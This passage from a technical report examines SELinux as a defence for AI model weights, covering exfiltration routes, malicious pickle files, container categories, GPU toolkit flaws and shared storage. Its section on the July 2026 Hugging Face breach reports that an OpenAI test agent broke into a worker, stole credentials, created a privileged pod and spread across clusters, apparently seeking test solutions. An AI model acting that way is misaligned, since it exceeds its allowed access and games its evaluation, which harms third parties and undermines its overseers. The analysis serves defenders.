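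Their language, IFCIL, lets an administrator write requirements about such indirect flows as comments in the policy. A separate tool tests the policy against these requirements with a model checker, a program that searches all possible paths. The tool checked 39 requirements on the router policy, about 46,000 lines long, in less than two minutes. On the model server, a useful requirement would be that weights may reach the gateway only through `inference_t`. If a later edit let the publisher write to `output_t`, such a check could find the new path before anyone loaded the policy.

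The graph also shows what an attacker gains by taking over each program:

| Hijacked program | Data it can read | Data it can change | Direct network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Only what it downloads | New training data | Yes |
| Trainer | Training data, checkpoints | Checkpoints | No |
| Publisher | Checkpoints | Released weights | No |
| Inference | Released weights, requests | Answers | No |
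| Gateway | Requests, answers | What users receive | Yes |

No program can both read the weights and use the network. An attacker who takes over the gateway, the program most exposed to the internet, cannot open the weights file. The attacker would also have to take over the inference program, perhaps by sending it a malformed request, and then pass the weights out through the output files.

Once he has done that, SELinux cannot stop him. The inference program has permission to write output, and the kernel does not check whether that output is an answer or part of the weights. A multi-level policy like the one Red Hat supplies would not stop him either, because the inference program would need an exemption from it to answer users.

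Limiting the volume of outgoing data is more promising. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for protecting weights against the most capable attackers, requires the systems that handle them to sit in isolated networks with a cap on outgoing bandwidth. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. If the gateway sends at most 1 megabyte per second, the 200-gigabyte file from the earlier example takes about 2.3 days to leave, and at 10 kilobytes per second it takes about eight months. A cap this low might suit a small text service but not a busy one, and, as with covert channels, a slow connection does little to protect training data.

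Logs can create a second route for checkpoints to reach a person. Researchers need to see how a training run is going, so the trainer has to write a log that `researcher_t` can read, and malicious training code could print checkpoints into that log a little at a time. Restricting the log to a few numbers per step in a fixed format would reduce how much the code could leak, but a separate program would have to enforce the format.

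### Reaching the weights without opening the file

The policy so far covers programs that open files in the normal way. The weights also exist in memory, and copies sometimes end up in unintended places on disk.

| Route | How it exposes the weights | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | A debugger can read all the memory of the process it traces | Give no domain the `ptrace` permission over `trainer_t`, `publisher_t` or `inference_t`, and turn on `deny_ptrace` |
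| Crash dumps | When a program crashes, the system may save its memory to disk | Turn off dumps for these three programs, and give the dump directory a type that no login domain can read |
| Swap | The kernel moves memory contents to disk when memory runs short | Run without swap, or encrypt it with a key that the machine discards at shutdown |
| Backups | The backup program copies the files to a machine where the policy does not apply | Give the backup domain no rule for `weights_t` or `checkpoint_t`, and keep separate encrypted copies |
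| Raw disk | A program that reads the disk device bypasses the file system and its labels | Let only the repair tools' domain read `fixed_disk_device_t`, and let no login domain start those tools |
| Relabelling | A file with a new type falls under that type's rules | Let only `setfiles_t` change labels to or from the two weight types, and protect its list of paths |

Debugging is the easiest of these routes to overlook, because developers do it every day. It can be blocked with `deny_ptrace`, an SELinux boolean, which is a switch that turns a group of rules on or off without a new policy. Red Hat says that turning it on protects a system in enforcing mode against CVE-2019-13272, a kernel flaw that let a local user gain root through the debugging interface. *CASPR* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same flaw to illustrate a policy that grants too much. With the switch off, an attacker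 could manipulate a child process that should have been off limits. Turning it on also blocks the debugging tools that researchers use when a training run hangs. They could debug on another machine, with a small model that is not worth stealing.

SELinux alone cannot keep weights out of swap, because the kernel itself moves memory to disk without any process requesting access. How much ends up in swap depends on how the program loaded the weights. The kernel can discard unmodified pages of a mapped file and read them again later, so it does not need to swap them out. But if a program splits the weights into slices for several GPUs, those slices are new data in memory, and the kernel may well write them to disk.

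The backup program fails when the policy stops it from reading the weights, and the quickest fix for whoever sees the error is to give the program access to everything. The assertion about `weights_t` would block that change for the released weights but not for the checkpoints, so a careful policy author would add a similar assertion for `checkpoint_t`.

Relabelling can also happen without an attacker. Red Hat warns that users and processes may label files incorrectly while a system is in permissive mode, and that files created while SELinux is off get no label. When SELinux comes back on after being disabled, the system relabels everything from its list of path patterns. The policy therefore needs an entry for each of its four directories, such as this one:

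```
/srv/model/release(/.*)?    system_u:object_r:weights_t:s0
```

### Model files that run code

Loading a model can mean running a program that somebody else wrote. Many models use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out while it loads the file. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the formats that the main machine learning frameworks recommend:

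| Format or setting | What can happen on loading |
|---|---|
| PyTorch with `weights_only=False` | The file can run any code |
| PyTorch with `weights_only=True` | A restricted reader accepts only arrays and simple values, and the user supplies the model's code separately |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | The file can run any code, by design |
| Keras with `safe_mode=True` | Keras refuses one known way of embedding code |
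| ONNX | The model can use only a fixed set of operations |

They then looked for flaws in the formats and settings that are advertised as safe but still store a complete model. They found six previously unreported flaws, some of them in Keras's safe mode, and each let a model file run arbitrary code. A file that contains only weights is safer, but the user still has to trust the source of the code that defines the model.

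Scanners don't catch every malicious model file. In early 2025 researchers disclosed CVE-2025-1550, a flaw in how Keras finds and builds a model's components that let a Keras file run code even in safe mode. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, added detection rules for it, but Digregorio and colleagues found that other scanners on the site still missed such files weeks later.

On the illustrative server, no rule for data files grants the `execute` permission. This prevents anyone from starting a data file as a program, but it doesn't stop a malicious pickle file, because the Python interpreter is already running and only has to read the file. The file's code then runs with the rights of the domain that loaded it. In `trainer_t` it can read the training data and corrupt checkpoints, and in `inference_t` it can read the weights and write them into the answers. In either domain,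 it cannot open a network connection, install itself elsewhere on the machine or read another service's files.

A malicious checkpoint would do the most harm in the publisher, which reads every checkpoint and writes every release. Code that runs there can replace the model that all users get. A publisher that only copies bytes never runs the code in a checkpoint. If checkpoints need converting from pickle to safetensors, a separate program should do this in its own domain, with access to one checkpoint at a time.

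Some evidence suggests that narrow rules suit model software well. In a later study, *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues recorded the requests that models made to the kernel while loading, answering and training. These requests were few and predictable in each phase, so the researchers could list the expected ones and treat anything else as suspicious. They tested the method on 77,974 real models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from earlier work, and observed no missed attacks or false alarms.

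Those results cover attacks on the host machine, but not a malicious model that stays within the expected actions, for example by hiding data in its answers. The method also uses a different list for each phase, whereas a process under SELinux normally keeps the same rights from loading to shutdown. A policy author could approximate these separate lists by having a short-lived program load and check each new file before the inference program reads it.

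### The 2025 test with ResNet-18

Published tests of SELinux on AI servers are rare. ADMIN Magazine's *Securing AI model deployments with SELinux* (2025) describes one on RHEL 9. The testers deployed ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, behind a web interface built with the Python toolkit Flask. They tried four attacks: changing the model file, running unauthorised workloads, stealing files and tampering with directories. They ran the attacks in both permissive mode, where only Unix permissions apply, and enforcing mode. According to the article's summary, SELinux could block unauthorised access, modification and misuse of computing resources.

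Comparing the two modes is sensible because the machine, labels and policy stay the same. But the result depends heavily on the Unix permissions. If these already forbid an access, the attack fails in both modes. If the testers left the files readable or writable by everyone, SELinux stops an attack that an ordinary `chmod` command would also have stopped. The comparison is most informative for attackers whom Unix permissions cannot stop, such as root or a hijacked Flask process that owns the files. The methodology omits whether any attacker held root and which domain the Flask service ran in.

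The example file label, `public_content_t`, is a poor choice for secret weights. Red Hat's policy provides it for files that several services share, such as a web server, an FTP server and a Samba file server. These services can normally read such files but not change them, so the label makes some sense in a test of tampering. But it would let exposed services read the weights, and an attacker is likely to hijack those services first. With a private type like `weights_t`, no process could read the weights until a policy rule allowed it.

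The methodology also calls `staff_u` a role, but it is an SELinux user intended for people who may switch to an administrative role. If the attackers logged in as `staff_u`, what they could do depends largely on whether they could switch roles, for instance with `sudo`.

The test is weak evidence that SELinux can protect valuable weights, though it suggests that SELinux can run alongside a PyTorch service. A more demanding test would give the attacker a root shell in a confined login domain and, in a separate run, let the attacker execute code inside the Flask process. Under the illustrative policy, the root shell should be unable to read the weights, but the code inside the Flask process should be able to read them if that process also runs inference.

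### Writing the rules and getting them wrong

The eight rules for data files have to fit into a much larger policy. Xiao and colleagues say a typical SELinux policy has about 100,000 rules. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *USEC*, counted 320 policy modules and 5,428 path patterns for assigning labels in one version of UOS, a Chinese Linux system.

Jiang and colleagues describe a case much like the model server. A security company wants only its own program to access the program's data, administrators to install updates without altering that data, and an auditor to read only the logs. In SELinux, the company has to define new types, write path patterns for each Linux distribution, connect the types to existing domains, and add users, roles and constraints. If a distribution later moves a directory or renames a domain, the company may have to change several of these parts together.

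A policy that grants too little access breaks software, and people notice quickly. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an administrator who moves a web server from port 80 to port 3131 without updating the labels, after which the server may fail to start. Jiang and colleagues report that Dell's Storage Data Collector failed to start in enforcing mode even though all its Unix permissions were correct, and that many companies turn SELinux off by default. A policy that grants too much access causes no errors, so it can stay in place for years.

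The standard repair tool makes the second kind of mistake more likely. `audit2allow` reads the refusals in the log and writes rules that would permit them. If the backup program has tried to read a checkpoint, the tool produces something like this:

```
allow backup_t checkpoint_t:file { open read };
```

The rule makes the error go away, but the tool has no information about whether the backup program should have access to the checkpoint. It would produce the same kind of rule from an attacker's failed attempts.

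Xiao and colleagues built CASPR to automate more of the work. It groups types that have similar existing rules, file locations, log entries and group memberships, then recommends a group's rules for new members, with an average accuracy of about 92%. This should save time on ordinary software, but the recommendations are doubtful for model weights, because `weights_t` is meant to stop programs from treating the weights like the files around them. If the weights are in a directory next to web content, CASPR may recommend letting the web server read them.

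Other researchers have looked for errors in existing rules. In *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis*, Jain, Sum and colleagues (2025) turned policies into graphs and trained models to classify rules by type of violation. Their best model reached 95% accuracy, but the largest dataset had only 455 rules, all synthetic. With an earlier, finer set of categories, the models found at most a quarter of the cases where a system process lacked access it needed. Accuracy rose after the researchers merged several categories, so part of the improvement came from the easier task.

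One of their categories treats a program that can both read and write sensitive data as a violation of separation of duties. The trainer on the illustrative server needs both kinds of access to checkpoints, because it saves them and resumes from them after a crash, so such judgements depend heavily on context.

Formal tools avoid this guesswork by testing a policy against requirements that a person has stated. They can also find errors that the compiler accepts. In the router policy, Ceragioli and colleagues found groups of types with circular definitions. The compiler gave no warning and produced a policy whose behaviour could not be predicted from the source. K-SELinux, a newer tool that simulates how a policy behaves, found conflicts in Fedora and Android policies that older tools had missed, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *Policy as Code*.

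*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), which covers access policies in general, advises against relying on language models alone to read or write policies. The models it tested could explain a policy consistently but still fail to write one with the same meaning, and a small difference can give too many people access without anyone noticing. The paper's tool first computes exactly which requests a policy permits. A language model then simplifies the description, and the tool discards the simplified version if it doesn't match the computed one closely enough.

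USEC, the system that Jiang and colleagues propose, reduces how much a policy author has to write. Its rules start from the resource and list who may use it, so an author could protect a weights file without first working through every domain on the machine. USEC's own developers report that it needed 11 modules on UOS, where SELinux had 320. Part of that reduction comes from protecting less, because USEC guards only declared resources. If an author declares the weights file but forgets the crash dumps or the raw disk, those routes to the weights stay open, whereas SELinux would at least refuse a confined program that had no rule for them.

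## Clusters: containers, GPUs and shared storage

The policy for one server gave each program its own domain and each kind of file its own type. Such a policy is harder to write in advance for a cluster, because jobs from different teams or customers share machines, often for only a few minutes, and read their data from storage that hundreds of machines use at once. Writing new types for every job is impractical, so clusters usually run each job in a container, and SELinux separates the containers by category.

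### One kernel for every container

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel allows to see only part of the machine. They have their own directory tree and process list, and usually their own network address. A virtual machine boots its own kernel, but all the containers on a machine share one, so a single kernel flaw can expose all of them. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that containers "don't contain" for this reason. It adds that user namespaces, a kernel feature that gives each container its own user numbers, may make the problem worse. They can make root inside a container harmless outside it, but they also let ordinary programs reach parts of the kernel that otherwise only root can use.

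The restricted view also fails when someone misconfigures it, for instance by giving a container access to another customer's directory. SELinux can catch this kind of mistake because it checks the labels on files even when they are visible inside the container.

On Red Hat's systems, containers normally run in the domain `container_t`, and their files have the type `container_file_t`. Red Hat gives this rule to connect the two:

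```
allow container_t container_file_t:file
      { getattr open read write append ioctl lock };
```

By itself, the rule would let every container read and overwrite the files of every other container. Categories prevent this. The runtime, the program that starts containers (Docker and Podman are examples), gives each new container two different categories, which it picks at random from the 1,024 available. The files that the container creates get the same two. Their order does not matter, so the number of possible pairs is

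$$\binom{1024}{2} = \frac{1024 \times 1023}{2} = 523{,}776$$

*Understanding SELinux labels for container runtimes* rounds this to 500,000 containers on one host. Developers created the scheme for virtual machines in 2008 under the name sVirt. In 2009, Smalley, one of SELinux's original developers, described it as a simple way to separate sandboxes and virtual machines without requiring user configuration.

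### A refused read of a neighbour's weights

Suppose two companies, A and B, rent containers on the same GPU machine. The runtime has given them these labels:

| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| Processes in A's container | `system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c12,c340` |
| Processes in B's container | `system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c77,c905` |
| B's weights file | `system_u:object_r:container_file_t:s0:c77,c905` |

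An operator makes a mistake in a configuration file, and B's weights file appears inside A's container as well. A program running as root in A's container tries to open it.

1. The Unix permissions do not stop the program. Unless the runtime uses user namespaces, root in the container has the same user number as root on the host.
2. The `allow` rule does not stop it either, because the process is in `container_t` and the file has the type `container_file_t`.
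3. The kernel then compares categories. The process may read the file only if its own categories include all of the file's. A's container has 12 and 340, and the file has 77 and 905, so the kernel refuses.

The log would contain a record like this one:

```
avc: denied { read } for pid=40312 comm="python3" name="model.safetensors"
     scontext=system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c12,c340
     tcontext=system_u:object_r:container_file_t:s0:c77,c905
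     tclass=file permissive=0
```

The record can confuse an administrator who looks only at the types, because the policy already allows that combination. Adding another `allow` rule would change nothing. Sharing only one of the file's two categories would not help A either, because the process needs both.

If A's program instead reached a file with the type `weights_t` from the single-server policy, the kernel would refuse access at the second step. Walsh, a Red Hat engineer, explains that a container can access another container or the host only if a policy rule allows it and the categories match. Types mainly protect the host from containers, and categories protect containers from one another.

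### How the separation gets lost

If a container restarts with a new random pair of categories, it can't read the files labeled with its old pair. *Understanding SELinux Labels for Container Runtimes* opens with a question from a user who had this problem after rebuilding a container. B would lose access to its weights in the same way at the next software upgrade. To prevent this, an administrator can set a permanent pair in the container's configuration or have the runtime relabel the files each time it starts the container.

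Docker and Podman relabel the mounted files if the administrator adds an option to the mount. Capital `:Z` gives the files the new container's own categories. Lower-case `:z` gives them the shared type with no categories, so that several containers can use them. According to Red Hat, all containers can by default read a file that has the shared type and no categories. The rule above also lets them write to it, if the Unix permissions allow. Typing `:z` instead of `:Z` can therefore open B's weights to every container that can reach the file. In the example with the mistaken mount, `:Z` would also have given A access, because the runtime would have relabelled B's file for A.

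The scheme doesn't cover people who log in to the machine. Red Hat's *Using Multi-Category Security (MCS) for data confidentiality* lists containers, virtual machines and sandboxes among the things the targeted policy configures categories for, but it doesn't list users. An administrator with an ordinary unconfined login can read both A's and B's files.

Categories also don't separate the stages of a pipeline. The single-server policy kept the inference program off the network and the gateway away from the weights. If both run in `container_t`, they have the same rights, which normally include network access. A hijacked inference server can then send its weights directly over the network. To keep the narrower rules, a developer still has to write a domain for each kind of container, and can use categories within each domain to separate customers.

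### What a privileged container gives up

Some containers have to manage the machine they run on, for example to install a GPU driver or collect measurements. Runtimes offer a "privileged" setting for them, which removes most of the separation at once:

| Protection | Ordinary container | Privileged container |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A limited set | All of root's |
| Devices | A few harmless ones, plus any that the administrator adds | All of the host's, including raw disks |
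| Filter on requests to the kernel | On | Off |
| SELinux domain | `container_t` | Usually `spc_t`, to which the policy allows nearly everything |
| Categories | Its own pair | No effect |

A program in the privileged container can read the raw disk, which holds every customer's weights, and can load code into the kernel. It can do this while SELinux is still on and `getenforce`, the command that shows its mode, still prints "Enforcing".

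On most clusters, people start containers without logging in to the machines. They send a request to Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs containers across many computers. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, chooses a machine (a node) for each pod, and has the container runtime on that node start it. Anyone whose account may create privileged pods can therefore become root on a node without having its password or exploiting a flaw. In effect, they are an administrator of the node's SELinux policy, whether or not they know it.

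Kubernetes can reject such requests through admission control, which checks new pods before accepting them. A rule against privileged pods and pods that mount the host's directories prevents people and programs that use the cluster from bypassing the SELinux separation with these pods. The kernel can't do this itself because the runtime has already chosen the container's label by the time the container reaches the kernel.

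### GPU memory belongs to the driver

A program reaches a GPU through device files such as `/dev/nvidia0`. The kernel can label these like any other file. In the single-server policy, the GPU could have a type of its own, and only the trainer and the inference program would get a rule for it:

```
allow { trainer_t inference_t } gpu_device_t:chr_file
      { open read write map ioctl getattr };
```

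This keeps the intake program and the gateway away from the GPU, so an attacker who hijacks either one has much less chance to attack the GPU driver.

SELinux has little control over how a program uses a GPU after the program opens the device. The program allocates memory, copies arrays and starts computations by sending commands to the driver, mostly through a general-purpose call named `ioctl`. SELinux can allow or deny `ioctl` commands by number, but the details of each command are in a block of data that only the driver interprets. SELinux therefore cannot distinguish a program that copies its own weights from one that tries to read someone else's.

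If A and B share one GPU, both need to open the same device file, so a label on that file cannot separate A's GPU memory from B's. The driver records which memory belongs to whom, and the GPU's memory hardware enforces the separation. Some NVIDIA GPUs can be divided into hardware partitions, each with its own control file that the kernel can label separately. The simplest arrangement for valuable weights is to give a whole GPU to one customer at a time. Neither arrangement protects the weights from someone who controls the driver. Encrypted GPU memory is meant to address that threat and is covered in the section on confidential computing.

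### The container toolkit flaws

An ordinary container has neither the GPU's device files nor the libraries that match the host's driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds them as the container starts. It has to run as root on the host while handling settings and files that the container's author may control, which makes it an attractive target.

NVIDIA has had to fix its Container Toolkit repeatedly. In February 2025 it patched CVE-2025-23359, a race condition that affected the toolkit's default configuration. In this type of race condition, an attacker changes something, such as a path, after the program checks it but before the program uses it.

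CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit disclosed in July 2025, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025), the flaw was in the code that prepares a container before it starts, and could let an attacker run programs with elevated rights. Wiz, the security company that found it, lists all toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as affected. Wiz had shown a few months earlier that similar flaws gave access to sensitive customer data at major services such as Replicate and DigitalOcean, so the risk to other tenants is real.

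A third flaw, CVE-2026-24260, is another race condition. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, dates it to 1 July 2026 and scores it 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* states that version 1.19.1 fixes it and that no available workaround meets Red Hat's standards for ease of use and deployment. That is mild evidence against SELinux as a defence here, since Red Hat has recommended SELinux settings, such as `deny_ptrace`, against other flaws.

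It is unclear whether SELinux limited any of the three in practice. That should depend on where the attacker's code runs. If a flaw only makes the host's directories visible inside the container, the attacker's process is still in `container_t` with its own categories, and the kernel should refuse most of its reads. But if the flaw makes the toolkit itself run the attacker's code, that code starts on the host, in a domain that needs very broad rights to mount file systems and set labels. The July 2025 flaw seems to be of the second kind, so SELinux probably would not have protected another tenant's weights. GPU containers may also run without SELinux confinement, because the quick fix when one fails under SELinux is to start it with `label=disable`.

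### Labels on storage that many machines share

When storage is local, the kernel that checks a label also controls the disk that stores it. With shared storage, one machine checks the label and another stores it, and a user with root on one machine may not be trusted on the other.

NFS, the usual Unix system for sharing files over a network, carried no SELinux labels for most of its history. Fedora Project's *Enable SELinux Labeled NFS Support* (2013) says that every NFS mount had to have a single label, usually `nfs_t`, or one that an administrator chose with the mount option `context`. If the weights are on their own share, each machine can still use this option to mount it with the type `weights_t`, and the rules from the single-server policy apply. But this can't separate containers that use the same mount, because all the files get the same categories, or none.

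NFS version 4.2 can send a separate label for each file. According to Red Hat, its server gained this feature in RHEL 7.3, and it is off by default because it caused unexpected refusals after upgrades. An administrator turns it on by setting `security_label` on the share. This works only if all clients use a consistent policy, according to the manual text in CentOS, because one client's labels may have no meaning on another, as described in a kernel change on Collabora. For example, a machine whose policy doesn't include `weights_t` has no rules for files of that type.

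*Requirements for Labeled NFS* (Haynes, 2014) distinguishes a server that can only store and transmit labels from one that also interprets them and applies a policy. Linux's NFS server stores labels and leaves enforcement to the client. A root user on a client can often turn that enforcement off, and can also change the stored label of any file whose owner they can impersonate.

Impersonation is easy in the common NFS setup because the server accepts the user ID that the client sends. Servers normally treat root on a client as an account with no rights, but root can switch to `modelsvc` locally and repeat the request. Kerberos makes impersonation harder by requiring users to prove their identity with cryptographic tickets, but root could still misuse the tickets of anyone working on that machine.

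Categories bring a further complication. A runtime avoids giving two containers the same pair on one machine, but it has no knowledge of the pairs on other machines. With 1,000 containers across a cluster, the expected number of matches is

$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} \times \frac{1}{523{,}776} \approx 0.95$$

so there is about a 61% chance that at least two containers have the same categories. This is harmless while their files are on separate local disks. On labelled shared storage, it would remove the SELinux separation between two unrelated jobs. The cluster software would have to assign categories centrally to avoid it.

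Lustre, a file system for large computing clusters, goes further than NFS by checking its clients' SELinux status. Buisson (2017) presented a design in which each client sends this status with requests such as opening or renaming a file. The status consists of the SELinux mode, the policy's name and version, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the policy. The server compares the status with a reference and refuses the request if they differ. If an administrator on one training node used `audit2allow` to let the backup program read checkpoints, the hash of that node's policy would change and the Lustre server would refuse the node's requests.

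The check is much weaker against a hostile root user, because a helper program on the client produces the status, and someone who controls the client could make it report whatever the server expects. In LKML's *selinux* (2017), a thread on the Linux kernel mailing list, Smalley pointed out that a checksum of the loaded policy file would also miss temporary changes to booleans. The Lustre developer replied that this was a problem, because he wanted to catch tampering even if it did not survive a reboot. With such a checksum, someone could turn off the `deny_ptrace` boolean and copy weights out of a running program without changing the hash.

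Lustre has another control, which works even if a client misreports its policy. *Mapping UIDs and GIDs with Nodemap* describes how the server sorts clients into groups by network address and translates the user IDs they send. The server treats users on clients outside every group as the unprivileged user "nobody", and a setting for each group determines whether root on those machines counts as root on the file system. An administrator could put the inference machines in a group where no user ID translates to the owner of the training data. Someone with root on an inference machine then couldn't read that data by switching accounts, but could still try to take over another machine's address.

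Getting labels to work on cluster file systems takes some effort. Red Hat's *Lustre mount with SELinux in enforcing causes avc denial messages* covers systems where a whole Lustre mount appeared as `unlabeled_t`, which caused access errors. BeeGFS, another cluster file system, stores labels only if the administrator configures every metadata server to keep them and the SELinux policy has a matching rule.

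Many clusters keep training data and checkpoints in an object store instead. Programs reach this service over the web and request whole objects by name. The client's kernel handles only the network connection. The store checks the program's credential, typically a secret key or a temporary token, and does not use SELinux labels. A downloaded copy gets its label like any other new file.

| Storage | Label that the client sees | What root on a client can do |
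|---|---|---|
| NFS without labels | One for the whole mount | Change it, switch off SELinux, act as another user |
| NFS 4.2 with labels | One per file, which the server stores | The same, and alter stored labels |
| Lustre | One per file, if configured | Falsify the policy report, but act only as users that the server maps for that machine |
| Object store | None | Take the credential and use it from any computer |

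For all four, only limits enforced by the server hold against a hostile root user on the client. An inference machine that needs one model should get a share or credential that covers only that model. SELinux on the client still helps against a hijacked service that has not gained control of the machine, and it can stop other programs from reading the credential file.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

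Much of an attack on a cluster can take place without any access that a kernel would refuse, as an intrusion at the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed. Hugging Face runs worker programs that process the datasets its users upload. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent took over one of these workers. The agent came from an OpenAI test of how well the company's models could exploit software flaws, and Hugging Face believes the agent was looking for the test's solutions.

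Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that a malicious dataset made a worker run code. The intruder then gained control of the node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It also found that its published software was clean.

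Hugging Face followed this on 27 July with *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary, which corrects one detail. Only one of the two weaknesses in the worker let the agent run code. The other let it read the worker's local files, including its source code and the secrets and tokens in its environment. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, whose names suggested a connection with the test. The only customer records it read were operational data about search queries. The investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

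Hugging Face's disclosure mentions neither SELinux nor any other mandatory policy. Nor do the summary that Schneier reproduces or the longer account in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. It is therefore unknown whether such a policy was active on the worker, and the breach can't count as a failure or a success of one. It is still possible to ask what a policy could have refused:

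| Access | Within the worker's rights? | Could SELinux have refused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own source code and secrets | Yes | Not while one program both held the secrets and read untrusted data |
| Its pod's identity token | Yes, by default | Only under a custom policy, for a job that did not need the token |
| Connections to internal services | Some of them | Partly, though a firewall does this more simply |
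| Creating a privileged pod | The cluster's rules allowed it | No, because Kubernetes decides |
| The node's files | No | Yes from an ordinary container, normally not from a privileged one |
| Other clusters, with stolen credentials | No | No, because the remote service checks only the credential |

The injected code first stole the worker's own secrets, and reading them broke no access rule. Elastic, a security software company, notes that injected code runs in the worker's security context, so its commands can look like those of a legitimate service account. SELinux would log no denials for these reads, because the injected code would also have the worker's domain and categories.

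A container policy should have helped most at the step to the node. An ordinary container runs in `container_t`, which has no rule allowing access to most of the host's files. According to noze, however, the agent created a privileged pod with the host's files mounted, which gave it root on the node. Even if SELinux was enforcing there, the standard policy would probably not have restricted such a pod. The podcast Dark Perimeter, a weaker source, reports that Hugging Face had no admission policy rejecting privileged pods. This fits the company's statement that it introduced stricter admission controls afterwards.

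The intrusion then spread to other machines through credentials. According to noze, a configuration error had given one shared credential administrator rights over several clusters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also finds that the agent relied mainly on exposed service credentials once it could run code. Each request carried a valid credential, so the kernels on the receiving machines had no basis for blocking it.

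A mandatory policy could have done more if Hugging Face had split the worker into two programs. The first would read the untrusted dataset in a short-lived container with its own categories, no secrets and no network access. It would pass the converted data to the second, which would hold the credentials and never interpret the original files. Code hidden in a dataset could then corrupt that dataset's output, but it would have no tokens to read, and the kernel would block it from connecting to the rest of the cluster.

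## The Play Machine: a server that gave strangers the root password

The agent that broke into Hugging Face controlled a node once it had root there. Russell Coker, an Australian programmer who began working on SELinux for the Debian version of Linux in 2001, wanted to show that root doesn't have to give that much control. In June 2002 he put an SELinux machine on the internet and gave everyone its root password. In *SE Linux play machine*, a message to a Debian mailing list, he told readers that the password was "1" and that they couldn't do any damage as root.

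Coker called the server a play machine, meaning a system where root is the guest account and only SELinux restricts what guests can do. Talks and documentation had left many people confused about SELinux. An ordinary demonstration was dull, because a normal user notices little except that `ps` lists fewer processes. Coker wanted to show that SELinux can provide all the necessary security without Unix permissions, although he advised keeping those on real servers too.

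The first play machine ran from 6 to 9 June 2002 at LinuxTag, a conference in Karlsruhe, and one on the internet followed on 17 June, according to *Root for All on the SE Linux Play Machine*, Coker's account of the first year in Linux Journal. The latest dated evidence of a running machine is from January 2015, when Coker made his latest one available through Tor, a network that can hide a server's location (Coker 2015, *SE Linux Play Machine Over Tor*). The project therefore lasted more than twelve years, on a series of machines and with long gaps, one of them over a year. Coker switched the machine off when he travelled because he wanted to be able to react quickly if someone cracked it. In 2010 it was down for almost a month, mostly because of bugs in a new SELinux policy he was writing (Coker 2010, *Play Machine Online Again with Xen 4.0*).

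Several other people also ran play machines. Coker (2004), in *selling root accounts on IRC*, complains that criminals were selling "root access" to play machines in exchange for stolen credit card numbers, although anyone could log in for free.

### Root in an ordinary role

Visitors really had user number 0, but many refused to believe it and compiled their own copies of `ps` and other tools, in case Coker had doctored the installed ones. One wrote assembly code to get his user number directly from the kernel.

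The restriction came from the label on a visitor's shell, `root:user_r:user_t`, whose role and domain are those of an ordinary user. Coker set this up with one line in the policy's list of users:

```
user root roles { user_r };
```

Knowing the root password didn't help a visitor switch to `sysadm_r`, the administrator's role, because the policy didn't allow his SELinux user to take that role.

Coker also had to remove the capabilities to change user ID and override file permissions from `user_t`. The default policy at the time allowed both so that certain system programs would work when ordinary users started them. This was harmless on a normal machine because an ordinary user's shell doesn't have these capabilities. A root shell does, so a visitor could have used them to access the files of other accounts in the same domain. Later versions of the default policy dropped both.

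Administering the machine required both user number 0 and `sysadm_r`, so Coker kept a second account, `bofh`, that had both. He tells anyone who copies the setup to give another account administrative rights before loading the new policy, since root will have no significant access afterwards. The targeted policy cannot support a play machine because it leaves logins unconfined, so Coker used the strict policy with some changes.

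### Three commands and the checks they meet

A visitor who wants the hashed passwords types `cat /etc/shadow`. Root owns that file on Debian, so the Unix check succeeds. The kernel then looks for a rule that lets `user_t` read files of type `shadow_t`, finds none and refuses. It also blocks access to the file's size and dates. *SE Linux Play Machine*, Coker's later page of questions and answers, explains that the names of such entries appear in flashing red in a directory listing because `ls` cannot find out whether they are files or directories.

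All of this depends on files being labeled correctly, and in June 2002 `/etc/shadow` was not. The machine had been online for less than a day when a visitor reported that he could read the file. It had the type `etc_t`, which ordinary users may read but not write. The programs that change passwords replace the file, and each replacement would have had the type `etc_t` again, so Coker had to write wrapper code that corrected the labels after each of these programs ran.

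Everyone tested the machine by running `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete every file on it. Root can ordinarily do this. On the play machine, the kernel checked for each file whether `user_t` could remove names from its directory and delete files of its type. `user_t` could do neither in `/bin` and `/etc`, so the system survived.

The command still deleted whatever `user_t` was allowed to delete. A colleague of Coker's had been using the LinuxTag machine for serious work, in the same role and domain as the visitors, and he lost all his files. Coker then gave him a separate domain, `user1_t`, and visitors running as root in `user_t` couldn't touch that domain's files.

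A visitor who could change the policy could have removed every other limit. Coker let visitors read the policy's source so that people could learn from it, but loading an altered version into the kernel requires an SELinux permission called `load_policy`. Switching to permissive mode requires another permission, `setenforce`, and an ordinary user's domain has neither.

Coker's *thanks.txt on my Play Machine* contains his replies to comments that visitors left in a file on the machine, which they could add to but not edit or delete. No visitor reports trying to load a new policy in these comments, but one did try to change the labels indirectly by creating hard links in `/root` to important system files. He hoped that the next relabelling would give those files the type that belongs in `/root`. This failed because `/root` was on a different partition, and a hard link cannot cross from one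 file system to another.

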